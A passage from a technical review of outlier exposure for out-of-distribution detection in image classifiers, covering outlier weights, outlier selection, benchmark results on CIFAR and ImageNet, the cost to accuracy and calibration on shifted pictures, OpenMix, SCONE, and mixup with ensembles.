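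If the network assigns the circuit board a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine, the distance from the uniform prediction is $0.81 + 9\times0.09 = 1.62$. With ten classes, this distance is at most 1.8, while the cross-entropy has no upper limit.

Compared with a uniform target and cross-entropy, this loss raised AUROC from 97.8% to 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.9% to 91.8% on CIFAR-100. However, it reduced accuracy more. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.1%, and to 71.3% without the confidence penalty. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the drop in accuracy insignificant, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments the ordinary uniform target reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points on the same dataset.

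### The weight of the outlier term

The weight matters most where outliers resemble familiar pictures. If a certain kind of picture is equally common among the cats and among the outliers, the loss is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of

$$\frac{1+\lambda/10}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is 92% for a weight of 0.1, 70% for 0.5 and 55% for 1. For pictures that occur in only one of the two groups, a sufficiently flexible network can satisfy both terms at any weight. A developer who cannot clean the outlier set well should therefore start with a small weight.

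Hendrycks and colleagues weight the outlier loss by 0.5 for images and 1 for text, values chosen so that accuracy hardly changes. Wang, Fang and colleagues tried weights between 0.1 and 2 and chose 1 for both CIFAR datasets. Weights are not comparable across different losses. For example, Liu and colleagues use 0.1 with a loss that squares energies, and Papadopoulos and colleagues use 0.03 to 0.09 with a loss that sums over outliers instead of averaging.

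Tuning the weight requires out-of-distribution validation images that differ from those in the final test. Hendrycks and colleagues made theirs from in-distribution images by averaging pairs, shuffling an image's 16 tiles, inverting its colours or adding speckle noise. This requires no new data, but it treats the average of a cat and a truck as out-of-distribution, whereas mixup labels the same image half cat and half truck. Combining mixup with their method therefore calls for other validation images.

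### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

Training with outliers from the beginning may work better than adding them at the end. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Classification error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 5.16% | 34.9% |
| Fine-tuned with outliers | 5.27% | 9.5% |
| Trained with outliers from scratch | 4.26% | 6.2% |

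They also report better calibration when training from scratch, but the calibration errors given for the two networks are identical to their FPR95 figures, which is probably a copying mistake. They used fine-tuning in their main experiments because it takes less time and memory.

This result comes from one network on one dataset, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is uncertain. Fine-tuning is the sensible first attempt for an existing network because it takes about ten passes through the data instead of a hundred. The exception is when the method adds an extra class, because Shah found that adding one to a finished classifier disrupted its internal features.

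### Choosing the outliers

The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under its precision-recall curve, which accounts for how rare OOD inputs are, was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Reducing the number of outlier images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset to 50,000 made almost no difference. A CIFAR-100 network trained with CIFAR-10 as its outliers hardly improved on one trained on clean data, which also suggests that ten classes are too few.

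The outliers used in training do not have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the network will later receive. When a network trained on house numbers was also trained with photographs of natural scenes and objects as outliers, its AUROC for detecting emojis and other icons as unfamiliar rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

Training on outliers can fail to help if they are too easy to distinguish from familiar data. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar pictures with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at recognising that other pictures were unfamiliar. For text, they got much better results after processing the Wikipedia sentences they used as outliers to look more like the familiar text. Without this processing, a network can tell outliers apart by superficial signs such as formatting.

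Wang, Fang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the combined error on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the expected loss on familiar inputs, $R_{\text{aux}}$ the expected loss on training outliers, and $\alpha$ the outlier weight. With high probability, the trained network's combined expected loss is at most

$$\min\bigl(R_{\text{in}}+\alpha R_{\text{aux}}\bigr) + \alpha\,C\,W(D_{\text{real}},D_{\text{aux}}) + \text{sampling error}.$$

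The minimum is over all settings of the network's weights. Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real and training outliers, that is, the least average distance the inputs in one group would have to move to match the other. The constant $C$ limits how quickly the outlier loss can change between nearby inputs. A large distance weakens the guarantee, but it doesn't mean the network will do badly, as the house-number experiment shows.

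*OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, nevertheless found that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble those used in training. For CIFAR, its training outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of its two test sets of outliers similar to CIFAR is Tiny-ImageNet. These training and test outliers share no classes, but both come from ImageNet, so a network could do well partly by recognising the style of ImageNet pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues saw broader gains, which may be because they used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that covers a wider range of pictures.

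### Random or hard outliers

Most randomly chosen outliers soon become easy for the network, so several methods look for harder ones. ATOM trains on outliers that are hard for the current network to distinguish from familiar pictures, and POEM selects outliers by sampling. Wang, Fang and colleagues compared these methods using FPR95, the share of OOD pictures that the network accepts. The last column shows the results of testing the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 pictures.

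| Outlier training | CIFAR-10, average FPR95 | CIFAR-100, average FPR95 | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform target | 4.7% | 43.1% | 29.4% |
| Random, energy margin | 3.5% | 36.3% | Not reported |
| ATOM | 2.8% | 37.8% | Not reported |
| POEM | 2.8% | 34.8% | 35.1% |

Choosing harder outliers improved the average results, but an energy margin with random outliers gave most of the gain. POEM did worse than random outliers on the CIFAR-100 images, which are the most similar to the known classes. Wang, Fang and colleagues' own method, which perturbs the outliers' internal features to make them as hard as possible, lowered this figure to 25.5%.

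Emphasising hard outliers in training can make a network worse at detecting easy ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the network got better at detecting the hardest unfamiliar pictures but slightly worse at recognising noise. A developer who selects hard outliers should therefore keep some random ones in every batch.

### Training without an outlier collection

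If no suitable dataset of outliers exists, a generative network can produce them. Lee and colleagues (2018) train one alongside the classifier. The generator learns to produce images that resemble the training data but lie near the edge of its distribution, and the classifier learns to assign equal probability to every class for these images. The two tasks depend on each other, because a better classifier changes which images count as borderline.

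Hendrycks and colleagues tested this method with its default settings, then fine-tuned the same classifier with real outliers:

| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC | FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 88.1% | 32.3% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| Generated outliers | 89.6% | 37.3% | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| Generated, then real outliers | 97.2% | 11.8% | 77.9% | 49.0% |

The generated images gave a small gain in AUROC and made FPR95 worse on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues reported better results, but they tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier, which requires knowing those kinds in advance. The generators of the time could not reliably produce larger images or text, so a modern generator might do better.

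Some methods also synthesise outliers among the network's internal features instead of generating images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, one such method, VOS, detected outliers about as well as plain confidence on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it raised AUROC from 77.8% to 81.3% for outliers very different from the training images, but only from 80.3% to 80.9% for similar ones.

WOODS trains on an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, of the kind a deployed system collects. It is trained to reject as many of the unlabelled pictures as possible while limiting both the classification loss and the share of known familiar pictures it rejects. In Shah's test, about half of the mixture was apple leaves. WOODS reached an AUROC of 76.2% on flowers, compared with 79.4% for separate yes-or-no outputs, which need no such data. Shah also found its training unstable.

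For regression, Hafner and colleagues (2018) proposed noise contrastive priors, which use noisy copies of the training inputs as outliers. The network predicts a mean and a spread. For an input $x$ with target $y$, noise $\varepsilon$ and a weight $\gamma$, the loss is, in outline,

$$L = -\log p(y\mid x) + \gamma\,\text{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma_y^2)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

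The first term fits the original data. The second trains the network to predict a wide distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma_y$, when the input has moved away from the data. Suppose $\sigma_y$ is 10 and the network predicts the right mean for a noisy input, but with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is then 47.2, and it falls to zero only when the predicted standard deviation is also 10.

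The noise has to be large enough to move inputs away from the training data, or the two terms conflict. When the input is a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, noise can cover most of the surrounding space. When the input is a photograph, noise covers very little of that space and leaves a visible pattern, which probably explains why noisy pictures failed as outliers for Hendrycks and colleagues.

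### Comparing outlier exposure with methods that need no outliers

Outlier exposure outperforms other methods on some tests but not others. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is still useful because it tested about 40 methods under the same rules. It classifies unfamiliar images as "near" if they are hard to distinguish from the known classes and "far" if they are easier. The table shows AUROC for training on clean data with confidence as the detection score, for outlier exposure with a uniform target, and for a strong method that needs no outliers.

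| Task | Clean data | Outlier exposure | A method without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 92.7% (RotPred) |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% (LogitNorm) |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 81.1% (largest logit) |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 85.7% (Generalized ODIN) |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 84.8% | 84.1% (RegMixup) |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 89.0% | 93.9% (ASH) |

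RotPred also trains the network to recognise how far a picture has been rotated. LogitNorm keeps the overall size of the logits fixed during training. Generalized ODIN splits the confidence score into two parts that the network learns. ASH needs no special training and removes most of the activations in a late layer at inference.

Outlier exposure had the highest AUROC on near-out-of-distribution images for all three tasks in this table, but its eight-point gain on CIFAR-100 may be misleading. That gain is an average over two test sets, Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure barely improved a CIFAR-100 network's detection of CIFAR-10 images. If the same holds here, nearly all of the gain comes from Tiny-ImageNet, which resembles the outliers used in training.

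Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet because they could hardly find training outliers that did not overlap with the test images. The more classes a network is trained to recognize, the harder it is to collect images that fall outside all of them. The best AUROC on the full ImageNet for near-out-of-distribution images was 82.2%, from ASH combined with heavy data augmentation and no outliers.

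Shah's 2026 test is more favourable to training with outliers, because the network is trained to recognise only five narrow classes and almost any photograph is an outlier. The energy margin beat the best method without outliers by 10 to 19 points of AUROC. The uniform target did less well at a strict threshold, with an FPR95 on flowers of 84.7%, compared with 74.5% for yes-or-no outputs without outliers. This is a single small task, so its results are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on others.

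Large pretrained models offer another way to avoid collecting outliers. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, can classify a photograph by comparing it with written class names. The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar picture is to check whether it matches any of the names well. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, CLIP was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same architecture at detecting pictures very different from the known classes, but its results were mixed on pictures similar to them. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled pictures, was better than the ordinary classifier on both kinds when Zhang and colleagues trained only a final layer for the known classes.

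Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune either model with outliers, so these results do not show whether outlier exposure would add to the benefit of pretraining. According to *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026), some methods for vision-language models use real or synthetic outliers, and others use negative prompts such as "none of the above". The paper proposes a method that uses only familiar data. If a vision-language model already handles a task well, a developer can test its scores on unfamiliar pictures before spending time collecting outliers.

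## What outlier training costs on familiar and shifted data

Training on outliers usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by about one percentage point or less. It can lower accuracy far more on noisy pictures of the known classes, and it makes the network's mistakes harder to spot. The size of these effects depends partly on which pictures the outlier collection contains.

### Accuracy and calibration on familiar pictures

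Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measured accuracy with several kinds of outlier training. Training the network to give uniform predictions on outliers lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 96.0% or 95.9% on CIFAR-10, depending on the outliers, from 81.0% to 80.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 85.2% to 84.9% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Training with an energy margin lowered it by at most about one point. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similarly small drop in accuracy when they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

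Where outliers look like labelled pictures, the outlier term competes with the classification term. The earlier formula for this conflict extends to unequal shares and ambiguous labels. Suppose one kind of picture is $r$ times as common among the outliers as among the labelled pictures, and a labelled picture of this kind belongs to class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With an outlier weight of $\lambda$ and $K$ classes, the loss is lowest when the network predicts

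$$p_k = q\,\pi_k + \frac{1-q}{K}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\lambda r}.$$

Every class receives the same extra amount, so the most likely class remains the most likely however large the overlap is, but the gaps between classes shrink. With $\lambda r = 1$, a picture that is 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog gets 35% for cat and 25% for dog. An ideal network would lose confidence but no accuracy, which fits the small losses above. In a real network, a smaller error can change the predicted class when the gap is narrower.

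Few studies directly measure ECE on familiar pictures alone. The formula predicts underconfidence. At a weight of 0.5, a clear picture of a kind that is a tenth as common among the outliers as in the familiar data should get about 96% confidence instead of 100%. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that outlier exposure markedly lowered a wide residual network's average confidence in its right answers on CIFAR-10. Lower confidence may improve the ECE of a badly overconfident network, but it would help a very accurate one little.

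A temperature below 1 can correct the average confidence, but it also raises confidence on any unfamiliar picture whose prediction is not uniform, which undoes part of what the outlier training achieved.

### Accuracy on shifted pictures

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy on shifted pictures by more than 10%. They trained 18-layer ResNets for 100 passes on CIFAR-10's labelled pictures, either alone or with added outliers from 597 ImageNet classes at a weight of 0.5, and averaged three runs of each. The shifted test data were CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, and pictures of the same classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, which the other studies did not find.

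Zhang, Feng and colleagues found losses of a similar size when they added Gaussian noise to the test pictures. In this table, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the network accepts when confidence is used as the score.

| Training set and outliers | Noisy accuracy, clean data | Uniform target | Energy margin | FPR95, clean data | FPR95, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shrunken ImageNet | 87.4% | 72.6% | 79.0% | 42.0% | 6.6% |
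| CIFAR-10, 597 ImageNet classes | 87.4% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100, shrunken ImageNet | 56.0% | 45.5% | 48.1% | 74.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 597 ImageNet classes | 56.0% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 74.6% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-200, the other 800 classes | 74.8% | 74.8% | 73.3% | 58.2% | 53.6% |

The ImageNet-200 network lost almost nothing when trained with a uniform target, but it also gained little from its outliers. This is therefore weak evidence that larger images or more classes remove the conflict.

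Noise probably does this damage by weakening the features that mark a picture as a cat. Outlier training teaches the network to make flatter predictions across a very wide range of pictures in which such features are weak or unfamiliar, and a noisy picture of a cat can fall within that range. Its logits are then close together, so a small disturbance can give the wrong class the highest logit.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues give a theorem for this conflict. Let $L_{\text{out}}$ be the uniform-target loss on an unfamiliar test picture, which is never below $\ln K$. The expected cross-entropy on shifted pictures is at least

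$$C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sqrt{L_{\text{out}}-\ln K}\Bigr] - 2d,$$

where $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures how differently networks of this type can behave on shifted pictures and on unfamiliar ones. As the outlier loss approaches its minimum, the middle term vanishes and the lower limit rises. But if the network can easily learn to treat noisy cats and circuit boards differently, $d$ is large and the theorem rules out very little. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reply that unfamiliar inputs are so varied that some will always resemble shifted ones. The theorem also concerns cross-entropy, which rises even when the network is right with less confidence, so the case for lost accuracy rests on the measurements.

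Much of the loss seems avoidable with a smaller outlier weight. In a separate series of CIFAR-10 runs with a uniform target, Zhang, Feng and colleagues varied only the weight:

| Outlier weight | Error on noisy pictures | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

The smallest weight gave most of the improvement in detection with less than half of the extra errors, so the usual weight of 0.5 looks hard to justify here. With an energy margin, a weight of 0.0001 lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% without raising the error. The baseline error in these runs differs from that in the previous table, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

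Zhang, Feng and colleagues also propose a fix that separates the class probabilities from the signal that an input is unfamiliar. Their network outputs one positive number for each class, and together these numbers define a distribution over possible class probabilities. Their proportions give the prediction, and a larger total makes the distribution narrower. For example, outputs of 910 for cat and 10 for each of the nine other classes give cat a probability of 91%. Outputs of 91 for cat and 1 for each of the others give the same probability but a much wider distribution. Fine-tuning widens the distribution on outliers and penalises any change in the class probabilities.

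With the shrunken ImageNet outliers, this gave 88.0% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and an FPR95 of 5.9%, so it avoided the loss while keeping the benefit. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 56.3% and 12.5%. However, the network may still classify a circuit board as a truck with as much confidence as before. A system that uses only the class probabilities does not benefit from this method.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain labels

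Li and colleagues use their result on shifted data as part of a wider argument that finding the known class that best fits an input is different from deciding whether the input belongs to any known class. An input can fit one known class much better than the others and still belong to none of them, or it can belong to a known class but fit several about equally well.

Networks are rightly unsure about some familiar pictures, such as the many ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues tested how well these photographs could be told apart from pictures outside the ImageNet classes, AUROC was only about 60%. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar pictures. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. Its training had not required it to learn features that separate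 trucks from dogs. Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure doesn't solve the problem, because the network still has only the known classes to choose from.

The formula for the best prediction supports part of this argument. With ten classes and a weight of 0.5 on the outlier loss, an ideal network gives 50% confidence to a familiar picture that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. It gives the same confidence to a clear picture of a cat-like object of a kind that is 2.5 times as common among the outliers as in the familiar data. Confidence alone therefore cannot separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, even after outlier training.

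The probabilities for the other nine classes do differ, however. The ambiguous picture gets 50% for dog and nothing for the other eight, while the cat-like object gets about 5.6% for each of the nine. The outlier loss is very high for the ambiguous picture and close to its minimum for the cat-like object, so using this loss as the score would distinguish them.

For outlier exposure, this is the best reply to the critique, which is strongest against classifiers that have seen only familiar data. Outliers supply the missing information, and the network can reflect it in how it spreads probability across the classes. The critique still has some force because this information covers only outliers somewhat like those in training.

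Another reply is that a detector should reject whatever the deployed network cannot classify well, whether the cause is a new class or a shift in appearance, as Averly and Chao (2023) propose in *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*. Uncertainty about the label is then much closer to what the detector should measure. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, report that complex detectors do no better than plain confidence at catching such failures. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that some shifts produce inputs a network should not try to classify, and that there is no universal definition of where harmless corruption ends and these inputs begin.

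A network may be right to reject a badly degraded picture of a cat, but that doesn't justify the worse results on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures after outlier training. The clean-trained network classified 87% of these pictures correctly, so most of them still contained enough information to classify, and outlier training made the network worse at using it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure makes misclassification detection worse, even though that task, like outlier detection, calls for low confidence on doubtful inputs. They trained three kinds of network with and without 300,000 outliers, after removing all pictures of CIFAR classes, and averaged the results over repeated runs. The table shows the average risk and the share of errors that the network accepts at a threshold that keeps 95% of its correct answers.

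| Network and data | Errors accepted, clean data | Errors accepted, with outliers | Average risk, clean data | Average risk, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 43.3% | 46.9% | 0.95% | 1.01% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30.2% | 38.8% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 45.9% | 0.57% | 0.82% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 65.7% | 71.1% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 56.6% | 63.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
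| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.8% | 70.4% | 6.6% | 8.7% |

AUROC barely changed for two of the CIFAR-10 networks and fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points for the other four. The harm is clearest on CIFAR-100, where it is large compared with the variation between runs.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by how the network's internal features are arranged. They divided the average distance between pictures of the same class by the average distance between class centres. Outlier exposure lowered this ratio. Tighter classes leave more empty space for outliers such as circuit boards, which makes them easier to detect. But a dog that the network mistakes for a cat already lies among the cats, and it becomes harder to detect when that class is tighter. Label smoothing compresses features in a similar way. The explanation is plausible, but the measurements show only that the ratio fell as the ranking of errors got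 worse.

The proposed fix, OpenMix, adds an extra class for rejected inputs and blends each outlier with a labelled picture, as in mixup. A blend of 70% cat and 30% circuit board gets the label 70% cat and 30% reject. The network trains on both the labelled pictures and the blends. After training, it takes its answer and confidence from the original classes only. The blends are closer to the known classes than raw outliers are, so they are a better stand-in for cat pictures that are hard to classify.

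The results for ResNet-110 show that both changes are necessary:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC for errors | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 94.3% | 90.1% | 73.3% | 84.9% |
| Extra class, unblended outliers | 94.0% | 91.2% | 71.4% | 85.5% |
| Blended outliers, uniform label instead of reject | 93.8% | 87.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% |
| OpenMix | 95.0% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

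OpenMix also lowered average risk from 0.95% to 0.63% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.9% to 7.4% on CIFAR-100. Better accuracy explains only part of this, since RegMixup was slightly more accurate on both datasets but had higher average risk than OpenMix, at 0.79% and 7.6%. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, OpenMix raised the average AUROC for detecting errors from 73.3% to 80.4%.

OpenMix is much less effective than outlier exposure at recognising unfamiliar pictures. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over six collections of unfamiliar pictures was 89.9% with clean data, 93.2% with OpenMix and 98.0% with outlier exposure. OpenMix therefore suits systems where mistakes on known classes are a greater risk than unfamiliar inputs.

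### When deployment inputs differ from the outliers

A developer chooses the outliers before knowing what inputs the network will receive. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on outliers from ImageNet improved detection on most collections but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. Adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs had the same weakness. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

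The strength of a shift can also affect detection. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) tests detection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images after training on the same type of corruption at a different strength. After training on mild corruption, the AUROC on severe corruption averaged 98% and was 78% for the worst type. After training on severe corruption, the AUROC on mild corruption averaged 89% and was 65% for the worst type. A network can therefore miss a milder version of the corruption it trained on. The comparison doesn't prove that mild corruption is better for training, because severe corruption is easier to detect anyway.

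The strength of this dependence varies by task. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied anomaly detection, where a network only has to recognise whatever differs from the normal data, and found that a small collection of random pictures was enough for excellent results. A network with many known classes has a harder problem, because training on outliers must leave the boundaries between those classes intact.

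*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues from experiments on CIFAR-100 that choosing outliers close to the known classes can improve detection. But closer outliers also overlap more with labelled pictures, which raises $r$ in the formula and reduces confidence further.

### When the outliers include known classes

Most unlabelled pictures collected from a system in use will show known classes, although collecting them seems a good way to match the training outliers to deployment. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) tested training with a mixture of 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, 50% noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% unfamiliar ones. (One caption swaps the last two shares, but the results match those reported elsewhere in the paper for 50% noisy pictures.) The table shows the results with house numbers as the unfamiliar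 pictures.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Noisy accuracy | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, energy as the score | 94.8% | 75.1% | 91.0% |
| Uniform target | 94.7% | 37.6% | 99.8% |
| Energy margin | 90.2% | 20.7% | 99.8% |
| WOODS | 94.9% | 52.8% | 99.5% |
| SCONE | 94.7% | 84.7% | 97.8% |

A uniform target halved accuracy on noisy pictures but barely changed it on ordinary ones. Ordinary cats appear among both the labelled pictures and the outliers, so the formula's classification term keeps "cat" as the most probable class. Noisy cats appear only among the outliers, so that term doesn't counteract the uniform target for them. A developer who checks only AUROC and accuracy on ordinary pictures would conclude that the training had worked almost perfectly.

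The effect would show up in calibration, though. If 40% of the outliers are ordinary known pictures and the weight is 0.5, the best confidence on a clear picture is 85%, so a network that is right 95% of the time would be underconfident by about ten points.

Small amounts of contamination do less harm. Bai and colleagues varied the share of noisy pictures for WOODS. Accuracy on noisy pictures was 76.4% with a share of 0%, 73.7% with 10%, 65.6% with 20% and 52.8% with 50%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 95%.

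SCONE, by Bai and colleagues, adds a stricter condition to WOODS. Labelled pictures must have an energy well below the boundary for rejection, for example below −10 instead of below 0. Noisy pictures lie close to ordinary ones in the network's features, so their energy falls too. Bai and colleagues prove for two classes that a sufficiently strict condition keeps shifted pictures correctly classified, because the gap between the logits becomes too large for the shift to close. The proof assumes that the two logits are always opposite numbers. Otherwise, a network could lower its energy by raising both logits equally, which would leave the gap unchanged.

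The gain also seems to depend on having noisy pictures in the collection. Without any, SCONE's accuracy on noisy pictures was 76.5%, hardly better than that of a network trained on clean data. In CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, which used shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers, SCONE reached 78.8% on noisy pictures, well below the 87.4% of the network trained on clean data.

### Checks before deployment

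Each check compares the network with a clean-trained one that had the same tuning budget.

1. **Familiar pictures.** Measure accuracy, NLL and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary validation pictures. If only the gap has worsened, fit a new temperature and test the unfamiliar pictures again. If accuracy has fallen, reduce the outlier weight or look for overlap with the known classes.

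2. **Shifted pictures.** Measure accuracy on labelled pictures with blur, noise, changes of lighting and, if possible, real shifts such as a new camera. Gaussian noise alone is too narrow a test. Repeat this for several outlier weights, starting at 0.001 or below, and count how many correctly classified pictures the deployment threshold would reject.

3. **Errors on known classes.** Plot the risk-coverage curve on familiar pictures and find the share of errors accepted at the intended threshold. AUROC for unfamiliar inputs gives no warning here, since it can rise while this share gets worse.

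4. **Different outliers.** Leave one whole source of outliers out of training, test on it, and repeat with another source. If detection drops sharply each time, the network has learned to recognise the collections, and new kinds of input will probably get past it.

5. **Known classes among the outliers.** Run the clean-trained network on the outlier collection and inspect the pictures it classifies most confidently, since known classes will tend to be there. Then look at 300 outliers chosen at random. If none shows a known class, the true share is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

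## Combining the methods with ensembles and with one another

Combining two methods helps most when each addresses a problem that the other doesn't. For example, training on outliers improves an ensemble considerably because it exposes the networks to unfamiliar images. But mixup and ensembling both lower confidence on familiar images, so together they can make a well-calibrated classifier underconfident.

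### Mixup in an ensemble

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. Its confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and is lower when they predict different classes. Its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence but worsens underconfidence.

Suppose three networks each classify 100 pictures as cat or dog. All three are right on 80 pictures and all three are wrong on 5. On the other 15, exactly one network is wrong, and each network is wrong on five of these. So each network is right on 90 pictures, and the ensemble is right on 95. If every network has 90% confidence in all its answers, the ensemble has 90% confidence where the networks agree and (90 + 90 + 10)/3, or 63%, where they disagree. The table shows the result for three levels of confidence.

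| Confidence of each network | Confidence minus accuracy, each network | Average confidence, ensemble | Confidence minus accuracy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +9 points | 94% | −1 point |
| 90% | 0 | 86% | −9 points |
| 80% | −10 points | 77% | −18 points |

The overconfident networks form an almost calibrated ensemble, and the calibrated networks form an underconfident one. The underconfident networks form the worst of the three ensembles, and strong mixup tends to produce such networks.

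In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found this pattern with wide residual networks and an alpha of 1. They tested three methods: deep ensembles of four separately trained networks; BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights; and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network 20 times with different units switched off. Mixup raised both accuracy and ECE for all three on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives figures for two of them, and for a corrected version of mixup.

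| Ensemble and data | Accuracy, no mixup | Mixup | Corrected | ECE, no mixup | Mixup | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 81.9% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| BatchEnsemble, ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
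| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 83.9% | 83.7% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 5.2% |

Wen and colleagues say that the problem also occurs on ImageNet, but a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% is too small to show much.

Label smoothing had the same effect as mixup, especially at strengths of 0.2 or more. AugMix, which combines several altered versions of one picture and keeps its label, lowered the deep ensemble's ECE from 0.8% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 2.1% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100. This increase could happen without soft labels if AugMix left the individual networks nearly calibrated, as in the middle row of the cat and dog example.

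### Applying mixup only to overconfident classes

The correction, confidence-adjusted mixup, switches mixup on or off for each class. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy for each class on validation images. In the next pass, it applies mixup only to classes where confidence is at least as high as accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup in more than 80% of the passes for cats and dogs, and in less than 10% for cars and ships, which are easier to classify.

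This kept nearly all of mixup's accuracy gain. It brought BatchEnsemble's ECE below its level without mixup, but left the ECE of deep ensembles more than twice as high as without mixup. Wen and colleagues suggest that deep ensembles with mixup were too badly calibrated to begin with. Another possible reason is that calibrating each member doesn't calibrate the members' average prediction, and separately trained networks disagree more than networks that share weights.

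Lower confidence is more useful on shifted images, where ensembles tend to be overconfident. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ordinary mixup lowered the deep ensemble's ECE from 9.8% to 8.0%, and the corrected version to 4.4%.

### Fitting the temperature after averaging

A simpler solution is to average the predictions first and then fit one temperature to the result. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, explain why the order matters with a score for two classes. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of the first class, and let $y$ be 1 for pictures of that class and 0 for the rest. The score is

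$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr].$$

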